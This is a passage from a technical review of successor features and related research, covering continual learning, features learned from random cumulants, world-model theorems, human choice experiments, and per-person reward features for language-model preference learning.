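Chua and colleagues argue that this produces true successor features, but their derivation shows only that L_ψ corrects errors in ψ along the direction of w. In the two-room world with the weights (0.5, 0.5), the correct successor features for Left are (1, 0). The incorrect features (0, 1) give the same value, 0.5, and therefore the same loss. If the weights move to (1, 0), the incorrect features give Left a value of 0 instead of 1. Training on other weights adds constraints, but the network takes w as an input and could meet each constraint with a different ψ.

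Chua and colleagues also compared the learned ψ with the exact successor representation in two grid worlds. After training, the average rank correlations between the two were 0.32 to 0.34. When the agent saw the whole grid, the correlations rose from 0.11, so training helped. The gain was smaller when the agent saw only its surroundings, because the correlations started at about 0.25. In one grid, an agent with fixed random features reached 0.29 under that limited view.

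### Two tasks, each learned twice

In the continual-learning tests, the agent alternated between two tasks and met each one twice. In the 10 × 10 grid worlds, each task lasted a million steps and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In one layout only the goal moved between tasks, while in another a passage through a wall moved as well. In a 3D maze of four rooms, each task lasted five million steps. Reaching a green box gave 1 and reaching a yellow box gave −1. The next task swapped these rewards, so the weights on the green and yellow features jumped from (1, −1) to (−1, 1).

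In the main tests, Chua and colleagues cleared the stored past steps each time the task changed. Over five runs, their agent matched or outperformed a DQN agent and agents with the earlier remedies against collapse, and on later tasks it benefited more from past experience. When they kept the old steps, the results were closer. In one grid, an agent with an extra loss to keep its features uncorrelated did slightly better.

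They also made two of the four rooms slippery, so that random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. Of the successor-feature agents, only the new one learned the second task when the slip probability was 0.3 or more. In some tests only the second task had slippery rooms, so ψ had to adjust to a sudden change in the dynamics. The slip probability stayed constant within each task, so ψ never had to adjust to a gradual change.

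### When the dynamics drift as well

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) tests agents in environments whose dynamics change. In the 3D maze, the slip probability followed a noisy wave between 0 and 0.45, while the rewards for the two boxes still swapped between tasks. In four simulated bodies (a cheetah, a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid), the body's mass changed every ten episodes but the reward function stayed the same. The agents did not observe the slip probability or the mass.

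Relearning w cannot correct for such changes. Suppose that Middle in the two-room world starts to fail 30% of the time, and each failure ends the episode with no reward. Middle's true successor features under the policy that takes C fall from (0.63, 0.63) to (0.44, 0.44), so Left becomes the better choice when w = (0.5, 0.5). An agent with the old ψ still goes Middle. Its regression for w has no error to correct, because w still predicts the reward of every step correctly, including the zero after a failure. The agent has to relearn ψ from experience.

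In the tests with changing mass, plain successor features learned well on the cheetah and the walker, but did worse than TD3, which learns values directly, on the four-legged robot and the humanoid. Chua and colleagues then added a mechanism from a model of memory in synapses. The agent keeps up to nine copies of the parameters of ψ in a chain. Ordinary training changes only the first copy, and after each training step every copy moves a little towards its neighbours. Copies further along the chain change more slowly, so they hold an average over a longer past and pull the first copy back towards that average.

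When the mass varied in a repeating wave, this combination generally did best. Methods that reset part of the network to help it learn new things did worse, and one of them failed completely on the humanoid. Six or more copies usually worked better than three. Larger TD3 networks still did worse, so the benefit did not come simply from having more parameters. The copies slow training because the agent updates them one after another.

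The advantage depended on the kind of drift. When the changes in mass were mild, applying the same chain of copies to ordinary action-values worked best. This version also did better than the successor-feature version on the four-legged robot and the humanoid when the wave did not repeat. With a random drift that tended to return to an average, the two versions did about equally well. Chua and colleagues suggest that the mass is harder to predict in these cases. A repeating wave also brings back old conditions, which makes memories of them more useful. They conclude that stability was the main bottleneck, but they did not directly measure the networks' ability to learn new things.

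The learning rates in these tests also make it doubtful that w acted as a fast estimate of the reward. For the four-legged robot, the rate was one billionth for w and one ten-thousandth for ψ. With the optimizer used in the tests, two million updates at w's rate would move each weight by only about 0.002. The agent could learn to walk with nearly unchanged weights because training could adjust φ and ψ to fit them.

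## What features a network learns from many rewards

The agents described so far separate predictions from rewards by design. An ordinary neural network does not, but training it on many rewards might still push its internal features towards a common form.

Agents often perform better when their networks also learn auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions such as the future sum of some signal other than the reward. In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) studied mathematically how learning these tasks affects a network's features.

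### Many heads on one representation

Their model computes the values of all states as

V = Φw

Φ and w have new meanings in this section. Φ is a table with one row per state and K columns. Each column is a learned feature, which assigns a number to every state. Together, the features describe states in a way that helps to predict values. The vector w now holds the weights of a head instead of reward weights. A head is the last layer of the network, which turns the features into a prediction. A network can have many heads, each with its own w, that share the same Φ.

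The agent follows one fixed policy. P is the table of probabilities that this policy leads from one state to another in one step, and I is the identity matrix. In temporal difference learning, an error in one head changes a state's features only along that head's weight vector, so a single head leaves most of Φ alone. Many heads with random weights push in all directions about equally. If there is no reward, their combined effect approaches

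dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

To see what this equation does, suppose walls replace both exits of Murphy's corridor, and the agent moves up or down with equal probability, staying where it is when it hits a wall. Three patterns over S1, S2 and S3 keep their shape when averaged over the next step. These are the eigenvectors of P, and P multiplies each one by its eigenvalue λ.

| Pattern | Average after one step | λ | Rate of decay, 1 − 0.9λ |
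|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| (1, −2, 1) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1.45 |

Every feature is a mixture of these patterns, and training shrinks each pattern at its own rate. A feature that starts as (1, 0, 0) is (0.45, 0.25, 0.12) at time 2, (0.23, 0.20, 0.17) at time 5 and about 0.12 in every state at time 10. The pattern that alternates between neighbours disappears first, and the constant one lasts longest.

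With K features, the set of all their weighted sums approaches the set of all weighted sums of the K eigenvectors that fade slowest. In the corridor, two features would eventually be able to express any values that change in a straight line from one end to the other. Lyle and Rowland order the eigenvalues by absolute size in their assumptions, but the rate of decay also depends on the sign, so a pattern with λ = −0.9 fades faster than one with λ = 0.1.

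The network thus picks up the structure of the environment without any reward, but its features also shrink to zero. A reward prevents this, but if all the heads predict the same value function, every feature ends up as a multiple of that function. Only the remaining difference between the features and these multiples lines up with the eigenvectors.

### Random rewards

The features stay different from one another if each head has its own reward to predict. Lyle and Rowland gave every head a random cumulant. With infinitely many heads, the features converge to

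Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹ Z

where each column of Z is a random reward function. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹, called the resolvent, equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which is Dayan's successor representation for the policy. Each learned feature is therefore itself the value function of some random reward.

The resolvent scales some patterns of reward more than others. In the corridor, it multiplies (1, 1, 1) by 10, (1, 0, −1) by 1.8 and (1, −2, 1) by 0.7. If the rewards of the three states are independent and equally variable, the constant pattern accounts for 96% of the variance in the resulting values, the second pattern for 3% and the third for less than 1%. So a typical learned feature has nearly the same value in every state, with a slight slope along the corridor.

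In general, the directions of greatest variance are the left singular vectors of the resolvent. They match the eigenvectors in the corridor because P is symmetric there, but the two can differ. Suppose states A and B both always lead to B. The leading eigenvector is again constant, (1, 1), but the leading left singular vector is about (0.9, 1) because the value of B, 10r_B, varies more than the value of A, r_A + 9r_B.

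Lyle and Rowland prove that if a network can have only K features, the first K singular vectors are the best ones for predicting the values of an unknown random reward of this kind. But training does not produce exactly those vectors. Z is random, so two runs give different features, though both sets favour the same directions.

### Frozen heads and a fixed policy

These results require a fixed policy, head weights frozen at their random starting values, and many more heads than features. The model also updates all states equally and without sampling noise, and it treats Φ as a free table instead of the output of a network.

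An agent trained on many rewards would normally learn a different policy for each one, so a fixed policy is a serious restriction. Lyle and Rowland also analysed heads that predict values for several policies. With infinitely many heads, the features change as they would under the average policy. In the corridor, heads for "always up" and "always down" would together have the same effect as heads for the random walk. The additional policies have no distinct effect on the features unless the heads for each policy start with weights in separate directions.

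The researchers simulated a four-room grid with 105 states, ten features, a random policy and no reward to test what happens when the heads learn too. They used 1, 20 or 200 heads. With 20 or more frozen heads, the features approached the smooth eigenvectors, as the theory predicts, but with a single head the features barely changed.

When many heads could learn, the features first resembled a smooth eigenvector, but later approached the one with the most negative eigenvalue, which alternates sharply between neighbouring states. In the corridor, that would be (1, −2, 1), the pattern that disappears first when the heads are frozen. Lyle and Rowland left the explanation to later work. The environment's transitions shaped the features whether the heads were frozen or learned, but the theorem correctly predicted which eigenvectors the features would approach only when the heads were frozen. Because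 these simulations had no reward, they don't show how features develop when the heads are learned and the cumulants are random.

Another test measured how well features computed for one policy suit another. The environment was a chain of 30 states with a reward of 2 at the left end and 1 at the right. For each policy in a sequence produced by repeated policy improvement, Lyle and Rowland calculated four eigenvectors and four singular vectors, and measured how closely each set could express the value functions of the other policies. The singular vectors generally did better than the eigenvectors or random features, but the fit worsened as the policies grew further apart. When the current value function was added to each set, the eigenvectors were better at expressing the next policy's value function.

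### Random cumulants in Atari games

The researchers then added random cumulants to an agent based on DQN and tested it on five Atari games. They were mainly interested in *Montezuma's Revenge* and a version of *Pong* that hid negative rewards from the agent, because features are most likely to collapse in games with rare rewards. They compared this agent with agents whose extra heads all predicted the value of the game's own reward, and with one that predicted the distribution of future rewards.

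The agent with random cumulants generally did well in games with rare rewards, especially *Montezuma's Revenge*. To the researchers' surprise, it also improved on several games with frequent rewards, although its results on *Seaquest* were unstable. The researchers hid common rewards in three more games to make them harder, but no agent learned to play those versions reasonably well.

These scores are only indirect evidence for the theory, because in Atari the policy changes during training, the heads learn, and the cumulants were not independent rewards for each state. A second, randomly initialized network produced a number for each screen, and the cumulant was 100 times the change in that number from one step to the next. The discounted sum of these changes is a weighted average of the later numbers minus the current one, so the heads learned to predict how far the network's output would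 move from its current value. Tuning may also have helped the agents with random cumulants, since the researchers searched over reward scales, learning rates and gradient limits for them, but over only two learning rates for the agents with several heads on the same reward.

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, identified that networks can lose their ability to fit new target functions during deep reinforcement learning, a problem called capacity loss. If rewards arrive one after another, their order could therefore affect the features the network learns. The model with frozen heads leaves out this effect.

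### Features for choosing actions

The singular vectors are the best features for predicting values, but not necessarily for choosing actions. In the corridor, the constant pattern accounts for 96% of the variance in values but doesn't help the agent decide where to go. If every state gives a reward of 1, every state is worth 10, so moving up is as good as moving down.

In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) worked out which reward features φ lead to the best choices on average when the future reward is unknown. The agent stores ψ for a single reference policy. It fits z to each new reward by least squares, then makes actions with a high estimated value Q̂ = ψ · z somewhat more likely than under the reference policy. A penalty with strength T discourages it from moving far from that policy.

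When T is large, the agent's gain over the reference policy is approximately proportional to

‖Q‖² − ‖Q − Q̂‖²

Q is the true action-value under the reference policy. The double bars measure only differences between the values of actions in the same state, so an error that raises all of those values equally does not count. The best features are the reward patterns that, relative to their size, create the largest differences in value between actions.

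For rewards that depend only on the state, the best single feature in the corridor is (1, 0, −1). It gives the three states the values 1.8, 0 and −1.8, so moving up from S2 is clearly better than moving down. The pattern (1, −2, 1) gives 0.7, −1.4 and 0.7, so both directions from S2 are equally good. When the two patterns are scaled to the same length, the sum of squared differences between state values is about seven times as large for (1, 0, −1).

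Ollivier calculated the best features for three kinds of random reward. The first, white noise, gives every state an independent random reward. The second rewards reaching one randomly chosen goal, and the third places several positive or negative rewards at random. The best features were the same for all three.

This makes sense because the gain is a quadratic function of the reward, so its average depends only on how rewards covary across states. White noise and random goals are alike in this respect. Scattered rewards differ from them by an overall scale and a constant reward, which doesn't affect the choice between actions. Rewards that tend to be similar in nearby states have a different covariance, so they could favour different features.

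In deterministic environments with a discount near 1, the best features vary slowly over long distances. They are close to the Laplacian eigenfunctions that did well in the comparison by Touati and colleagues, but generally not the same. The two agree if every transition is as likely in reverse. This is impossible when the state includes speed, because a moving body cannot reverse its velocity in a single step. With a discount near 0, the best features vary sharply, since only the immediate rewards of the available actions matter. Ollivier gives no method for learning the best features, and it is unclear how well the results hold when the agent moves far from its reference policy.

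### How the best features depend on the rewards

A second paper by Ollivier, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (2025), drops the requirement to stay near a reference policy. The agent now has a separate policy for every task vector z, and the objective is its average return over a chosen distribution of rewards, called the prior.

Because z has only a few numbers, many rewards have the same z. Ollivier proves that the best policy for z is the optimal policy for the average of those rewards, weighted by the prior. Suppose the prior is white noise and the only feature records the reward in S1. If the reward in S1 is 1, the average reward is 1 in S1 and 0 in the other states, so the agent goes to S1 even on a task where S3 gives a reward of 3.

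Under a white-noise prior, this average is the reward φ · z that an agent with successor features pursues. Fitting the reward by least squares and then maximizing the fitted reward is therefore the best way to use a given set of features under that prior. It may not be the best way under other priors, such as random goals.

The best features depend heavily on the prior over rewards. Suppose the agent can reach any state and stay there, the discount is close to 1, and there is room for only one feature. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another, and zero everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the better one. The best feature still has this form if the prior makes nearby rewards similar, but the similarity affects which two states the agent should compare. If every task is instead to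 reach a single goal, the feature can give each state a different number, such as its position, because that identifies the goal.

Ollivier considers the two-state feature too narrow for most purposes, although it is optimal for its prior. He proposes algorithms for mixing Gaussian rewards with goals and other sparse rewards, but it is unknown how much this would help.

Features learned from many rewards can therefore be stable only while the dynamics, the policy and the distribution of rewards stay fixed. In the corridor with random cumulants and frozen heads, for example, if only S3 ever gives a reward, every learned feature is a multiple of the same pattern, and changing any one of the three conditions changes that pattern.

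| Conditions | Learned feature for S1, S2, S3 |
|---|---|
| Random policy, rewards only in S3 | (2.5, 3.1, 4.4) |
| Rewards only in S1 instead | (4.4, 3.1, 2.5) |
| Policy always moves down instead | (8.1, 9, 10) |
| A wall separates S2 from S3 | (0, 0, 10) |

Adding heads or features would not help a network trained under the first set of conditions predict the values of a reward in S1. As in the arm-reaching experiment, the network's ability to predict a reward is not evidence that the agent pursues it, because the random cumulants do not affect the policy.

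### What competence at many goals implies

These results derive the features from a training process, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an agent can do. The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, one can estimate the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices alone. It calls any sufficiently accurate estimate a world model.

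The goals are instructions such as "reach this state, then take that action", and they can contain several steps or offer alternatives. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy.

The proof uses an agent's choices between bets to infer probabilities. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and an observer wants to estimate that probability. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can take action a first and then see the door open at most k times in ten attempts, or take action b first and then see it open more than k times. With k = 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success, so a perfect agent chooses b. With k = 7, the chance is 62%, so it chooses a. From the switch between 6 and 7, the observer can infer that the probability is roughly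 0.7.

More attempts give a finer estimate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, a depth of 1,001 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.02. If the agent is only half as successful as possible, the limit rises to 0.03. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.001 at the same depth, the error is only guaranteed to be below 0.0014, even with a perfect agent. That limit is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the requirement without knowing about such an event.

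The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A second theorem shows that the first result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step, because even an optimal policy for such goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

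Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agent on random movements, with more experience in some runs than in others. The agent always failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average. The procedure therefore tolerates some failures, at least in a small environment.

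*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or cannot see the full state. For random policies, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets achieves at least half the success rate of the better bet without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, so the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

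*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the claim that general agents need world models as a reason to train a language model to simulate agents' environments. Such training may improve agents, but it doesn't test whether their policies would have contained a world model without it.

"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. The theorem shows that the policy determines the transition probabilities, so an observer can calculate them by presenting many goals and recording the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses these probabilities to plan. Nor does it imply that the network stores them in a separate component or has anything like ψ and w inside. The observer must also know the agent's goal in each test, so the method recovers the dynamics but not the goal.

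An agent can do well on every reward of the form φ · w without meeting the theorem's conditions. The bets depend on how often something has happened, which a weighted sum of a few features of each step usually cannot express. Suppose a door leads to either a red or a blue room, with the same food and water in both and the same choices afterwards. An agent could act optimally for every weighting of food and water without its behaviour revealing how often the door leads to the red room.

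## How people choose when rewards change

People often have to pursue new goals in familiar surroundings. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) gives the example of someone who looks for coffee in a new neighbourhood, passes gyms and grocery stores on the way, and can later find them quickly.

Psychologists have mostly explained such choices with two kinds of learning. A model-free learner stores the value of each action, as Q-learning does. A model-based learner stores the dynamics and the rewards, and works out values by planning when it has to choose. A learner with a successor representation falls between the two because it stores long-run predictions and combines them with the current rewards. These learners react differently when part of a task changes, so experimenters can use such changes to tell them apart.

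### Changed rewards and changed transitions

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017), 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two fixed sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. For example, the sequence A1, A2, A3 might end in a reward of 10, and B1, B2, B3 in a reward of 1. Participants first said which starting picture they preferred.

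Participants then saw each sequence only from A2 or B2 onward. In some games, the rewards of A3 and B3 had swapped. In others, the rewards stayed the same, but A2 now led to B3 and B2 to A3. Finally, participants chose again between A1 and B1, which they had not seen since the change.

With a discount of 0.9, either change reduces the value of A1 from 8.1 to 0.81. A model-free learner keeps the old value in both cases because it updates A1 only when it passes through A1 again. A planner computes the new value in both cases. The successor representation predicts 0.81 discounted visits to A3 from A1, so when the reward of A3 falls to 1, a learner that uses it immediately gets the correct value of 0.81. But when A2 starts leading to B3, this learner corrects only its predictions for A2. It still predicts that A1 leads to A3, so its value for A1 stays at 8.1.

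People adjusted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but more to changes in rewards (t = 2.89). With 58 participants, this is a modest difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with control games in which nothing changed, people adjusted by about 1.3 standard deviations when rewards changed and 1.2 when transitions changed.

A pure successor representation cannot explain how well people adjusted to changed transitions. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid that takes a weighted average of the ratings from a successor representation and a planner. People also took longer to answer after transitions changed, which fits the idea that they planned more when their stored predictions were out of date. The researchers chose a weighted average for simplicity, but a learner that replays remembered steps to update its predictions could produce a similar pattern.

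*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that researchers had traditionally taken success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. The difference in people's success after the two kinds of change is evidence against a pure planner only if people learn new transitions as easily as new rewards. Momennejad and colleagues found no sign that either kind took longer to learn, and they designed a second experiment to further test whether a difference in learning explained the result.

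In that experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. A new condition, policy revaluation, changed only the rewards, but put the new reward behind an option people had little reason to choose before. A successor representation learned under the old policy predicts almost no visits there, so it should miss the reward, much as GPI misses C from Start in the two-room world. A planner that is merely slow to learn transitions should find the reward. People again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

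### A larger test with a different result

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues repeated the comparison in a preregistered online study of 520 people who drink alcohol (*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, 2026). The closest match to the earlier work was a group of 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash. They made 24 practice trips through ten connected states, then nine trips that started halfway and revealed the change. In the final five trips, they chose a path from the beginning without learning how it ended.

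| What changed | Standard successor representation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reward on a path that already paid a little | adjusts | mostly adjusted |
| The links between later states | does not adjust | switched no more often than by mistake in the control condition |
| A large reward in a state people had no reason to visit | does not adjust | adjusted about as well as to the first change |

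The difference between how people responded to changed rewards and to changed transitions was far larger than in the 2017 study. In the statistical model, the odds of switching to the new best path were more than a thousand times as high after a change in rewards as after a change in transitions. But people also found the reward in the neglected state, which a successor representation learned from their own choices should have missed. They had hardly ever taken the path to that state during practice, so extra experience of it does not explain the result.

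Musial and colleagues considered two main explanations. One is a planner that learns rewards quickly and transitions slowly, which the policy condition was meant to rule out. The other is a successor representation for a policy that chooses at random. In the two-room world, this representation predicts 0.3 discounted visits to each of A, B and C after Middle, so a new reward behind any of them raises the value of Middle. Participants could have learned these predictions in their first four practice trips, which took them down every path once.

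The researchers had not preregistered the random-policy explanation, and the model fits did not clearly distinguish it from the planner. On a measure where lower is better, a simplified random-policy representation scored 141 and the planner 148, with standard errors of about 6. Adding a model-free component to the random-policy version lowered its score to 129, the best of any model. Musial and colleagues consider this combination the most likely explanation but acknowledge the data do not settle the question.

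They also cite response times, which were shorter after changed transitions (529 milliseconds) than after changed rewards (576 milliseconds), although a planner would still have had to work through the steps. The 2017 result was the reverse. Participants in that study had partly adjusted to changed transitions, whereas these had not, so perhaps only the earlier group replanned.

Failing to find the expected pattern would not have ruled out a successor representation either. In simulations of this task, the standard version produced that pattern only when it discounted the future heavily, and with weak discounting it failed to adjust to any of the changes.

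Other participants did the task in a virtual bar, where they collected drinks instead of cash. There, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely less on the successor representation and more on model-free values. High-risk drinkers did not use the successor representation more than low-risk drinkers, though the researchers had expected them to.

### Old choices at new prices

In these experiments the reward moved to a new place once. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) studied a two-step task with several features and changing reward functions, which is closer to the setting Barreto and colleagues designed successor features for. They compared people with GPI, planning, model-free learning and a value function generalized over tasks, which estimates the values for a new task from those of similar old ones.

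The two-room world shows how a two-step task can separate these theories. Suppose someone has practised with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and now faces (0.5, 0.5). Averaging the old values gives 0.81 for Middle, which was worth that much on both practice tasks, though for different reasons. It gives 0.5 each for Left and Right.

| Strategy | First choice if C gives 0.7 of each | First choice if C gives 0.5 of each |
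|---|---|---|
| Planning | Middle | Left or Right |
| GPI over the food and water policies | Left or Right | Left or Right |
| Value function generalized over tasks | Middle | Middle |

Either version alone would confuse two of the theories, so both are needed.

Tomov and colleagues ran three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one. They concluded that people map old policies to new situations, but limited this conclusion to participants who were able to learn the task. A minority of participants made choices closer to those the generalized value function would produce.

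In a later brain-imaging study, *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025), 38 people collected three kinds of gem. On each trial, participants saw the current prices of the gems, some of them negative, and chose one of four cities. Their profit was the number of gems of each kind times its price, added up over the three kinds. The cities, numbered 1 to 4 here, held (120, 50, 110), (90, 80, 190), (140, 150, 40) and (60, 200, 20) gems of the three kinds. Participants had to learn these amounts by trial and error in each of six blocks.

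The training prices were (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). City 1 was the best choice when the first gem had the positive price, and city 4 was best when the second did. After 32 training trials, the researchers mixed in trials with no feedback and new prices that made city 2 or 3 the best choice.

| Test prices | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
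| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

A planner who knows all the amounts chooses cities 3, 2, 2 and 3. Someone who considers only the two cities that were best in training chooses 1, 4, 1 and 4.

| City | Planning | Reuse of old choices | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 16% |
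| 4 | 0% | 50% | 26% |

People reused one of the two old choices on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93% of the time, so habit alone doesn't explain the reuse. They earned 147 per test trial on average. Perfect reuse would have earned 165, perfect planning 180 and random choice 77. Perfect reuse earns only 10 or 20 less per trial than perfect planning, a difference that someone with a rough memory of the amounts could easily miss.

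Hall-McMaster and colleagues interpret the choices as the result of successor features with GPI, but the game tests only part of that method. Choosing a city ends the trial, so the gems found there are all there is to predict. GPI as Barreto and colleagues defined it would evaluate all four cities and pick the best one, just as it picks C in the second room. The prediction of reuse depends on the added assumption that people evaluate only the cities that were best in training.

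Poor memory could produce the same choices. After the scan, participants estimated how many gems each city held. Those who made larger errors about the two unprofitable cities reused old choices more (a rank correlation of 0.49). They may have tried to compare all four cities but not known enough about these two. On average, however, the researchers found no difference in error between the cities people had learned to choose and the others.

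People also chose city 4 far less often than the predicted 50%. Much of the shortfall came from trials with prices (1, 1, −1), where people split about evenly between city 4 and the best choice, city 3. Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that some participants may have used a generalized value function, judging each city by its value under similar prices. For example, a person could ignore the third gem because it was worthless in training, and still calculate the right profit for every training trial. On the test trials, that person would choose cities 1, 4, 1 and 3, so city 4's share would be 25%, close to the observed 26%. But they would never choose city 2, which participants chose 15% of the time.

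The experiment doesn't show that people would separate features from weights unaided, because the researchers had explained how prices and gems determine the profit and displayed the prices on every trial. A person who received only the total profit would have had to discover both the rule and the prices.

### Looking for policies and features in brain scans

In addition to recording choices, the researchers scanned participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity slowly and indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen. They trained a statistical classifier to distinguish the four cities, using scans taken while participants saw the results of training trials. They then applied it to the test trials, where guessing would give each city a probability of 25%.

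In the occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in vision, the classifier assigned 28.1% to the more profitable of the two old choices. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with control of action, the figure was 25.9%. Both figures were statistically above chance, but the evidence for the best city was not. People whose visual region showed a stronger signal for the more profitable old choice also tended to choose it more often (rank correlation 0.45), though this does not show that the signal caused the choice.

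Part of the signal could reflect the decision a person had made. When Hall-McMaster and colleagues excluded trials where the decoded city was also the chosen one, the effect remained in the visual region but not in the prefrontal region. The visual signal also appeared too early to come entirely from looking at the cities on the response screen, so it is reasonable evidence that people recalled the old choices. Hall-McMaster and colleagues argue that this signal is evidence against a generalized value function, which in its basic form should activate all available actions equally.

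However, the classifier recognized cities, and a planner who considered only a few familiar cities could produce the same signal. Evidence of stored features would be more specific to successor features, so the researchers used another classifier to look for the gem numbers of the old choices. They trained it on a separate memory task with twelve numbers. Its strongest result was 8.7%, compared with 8.3% by chance, and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This classifier had worked on new data from the memory task in three of the four brain regions, but the brain may represent numbers differently when people recall them to calculate a profit.

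### When the dynamics carry over too

Successor features are designed for tasks that differ only in reward, but people may also reuse what they know about the dynamics. *Generalizing to generalize* tested this in three experiments with mazes in which both the valuable goals and the actions needed to move could vary. In some versions, knowing how to move also gave information about where the reward was. People switched between transferring the two kinds of knowledge separately and together. Whether they separated dynamics from reward therefore depended partly on whether doing so was useful in the environment.

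People can also learn the abstract structure of a sequence and apply it to new items, as participants did in *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization*. A successor-feature model with no mechanism for this kind of transfer failed to reproduce the main effect, even after the researchers fitted its parameters to the participants' choices.

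## Shared preference features in language-model reward models

In the gem experiment, the researchers set the prices and recorded what people chose. Developers of language models have to work in reverse, using many of a person's choices between pairs of responses to infer how much that person values length, humour or plain wording.

### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward that comes from a second network, the reward model. This network takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers show raters pairs of responses and record which one they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

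P(y over y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if y leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The standard method fits one reward to all raters' pooled choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the drawback with a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A language model that always gives the more popular response disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives each response as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time.

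### One weight vector per person

In their reward-feature model, every person h has a separate reward:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

The reward here is the same weighted sum as in the two-room world, except that a network learns φ from data and the weights belong to a person instead of a task. Suppose the features are length and humour, and response A has φ = (0.8, 0.2) while response B has φ = (0.3, 0.6). For a person with weights (1, −0.5), A's reward is higher by 0.5 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.7, which means they choose A 67% of the time. Someone with the opposite weights chooses A 33% of the time, and the best prediction a single reward can make for both people is 50%.

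Training requires an anonymous rater ID for each recorded choice. Gradient descent adjusts φ, which all raters share, and a separate weight vector for each rater. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices.

For a new person, the system keeps φ fixed and fits only w_h to that person's choices. This is logistic regression on the differences φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. As with the 2017 agent's regression, the examples have to vary. If every choice is between two equally long responses, for example, the system can't learn the weight on length.

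### Why the number of raters matters

A model may predict its training raters' choices well and still do badly on everyone else's. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between its average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population, where the loss measures prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1. If m raters each rank n pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

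(1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · ( V₁ / n + V₂ ) ) ]

with g = ln(2 / δ). V₁ is the variance of the loss among a single rater's choices, averaged over raters. V₂ is the variance between raters in their average loss. Collecting more pairs from each rater shrinks only the term with V₁, while recruiting more raters shrinks the whole bound towards zero.

For example, with V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound takes the following values.

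| Raters | Pairs ranked by each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

The first and last rows both use 1,000 rankings. Even unlimited data from 20 people barely helps, because those 20 may not be typical.

For a fixed number of rankings, the bound is lowest when each ranking comes from a newly drawn rater. But that would be a poor way to train a reward-feature model, because one choice per rater gives very little information about that rater's weights. The bound only limits the difference between two losses, which could both be high.

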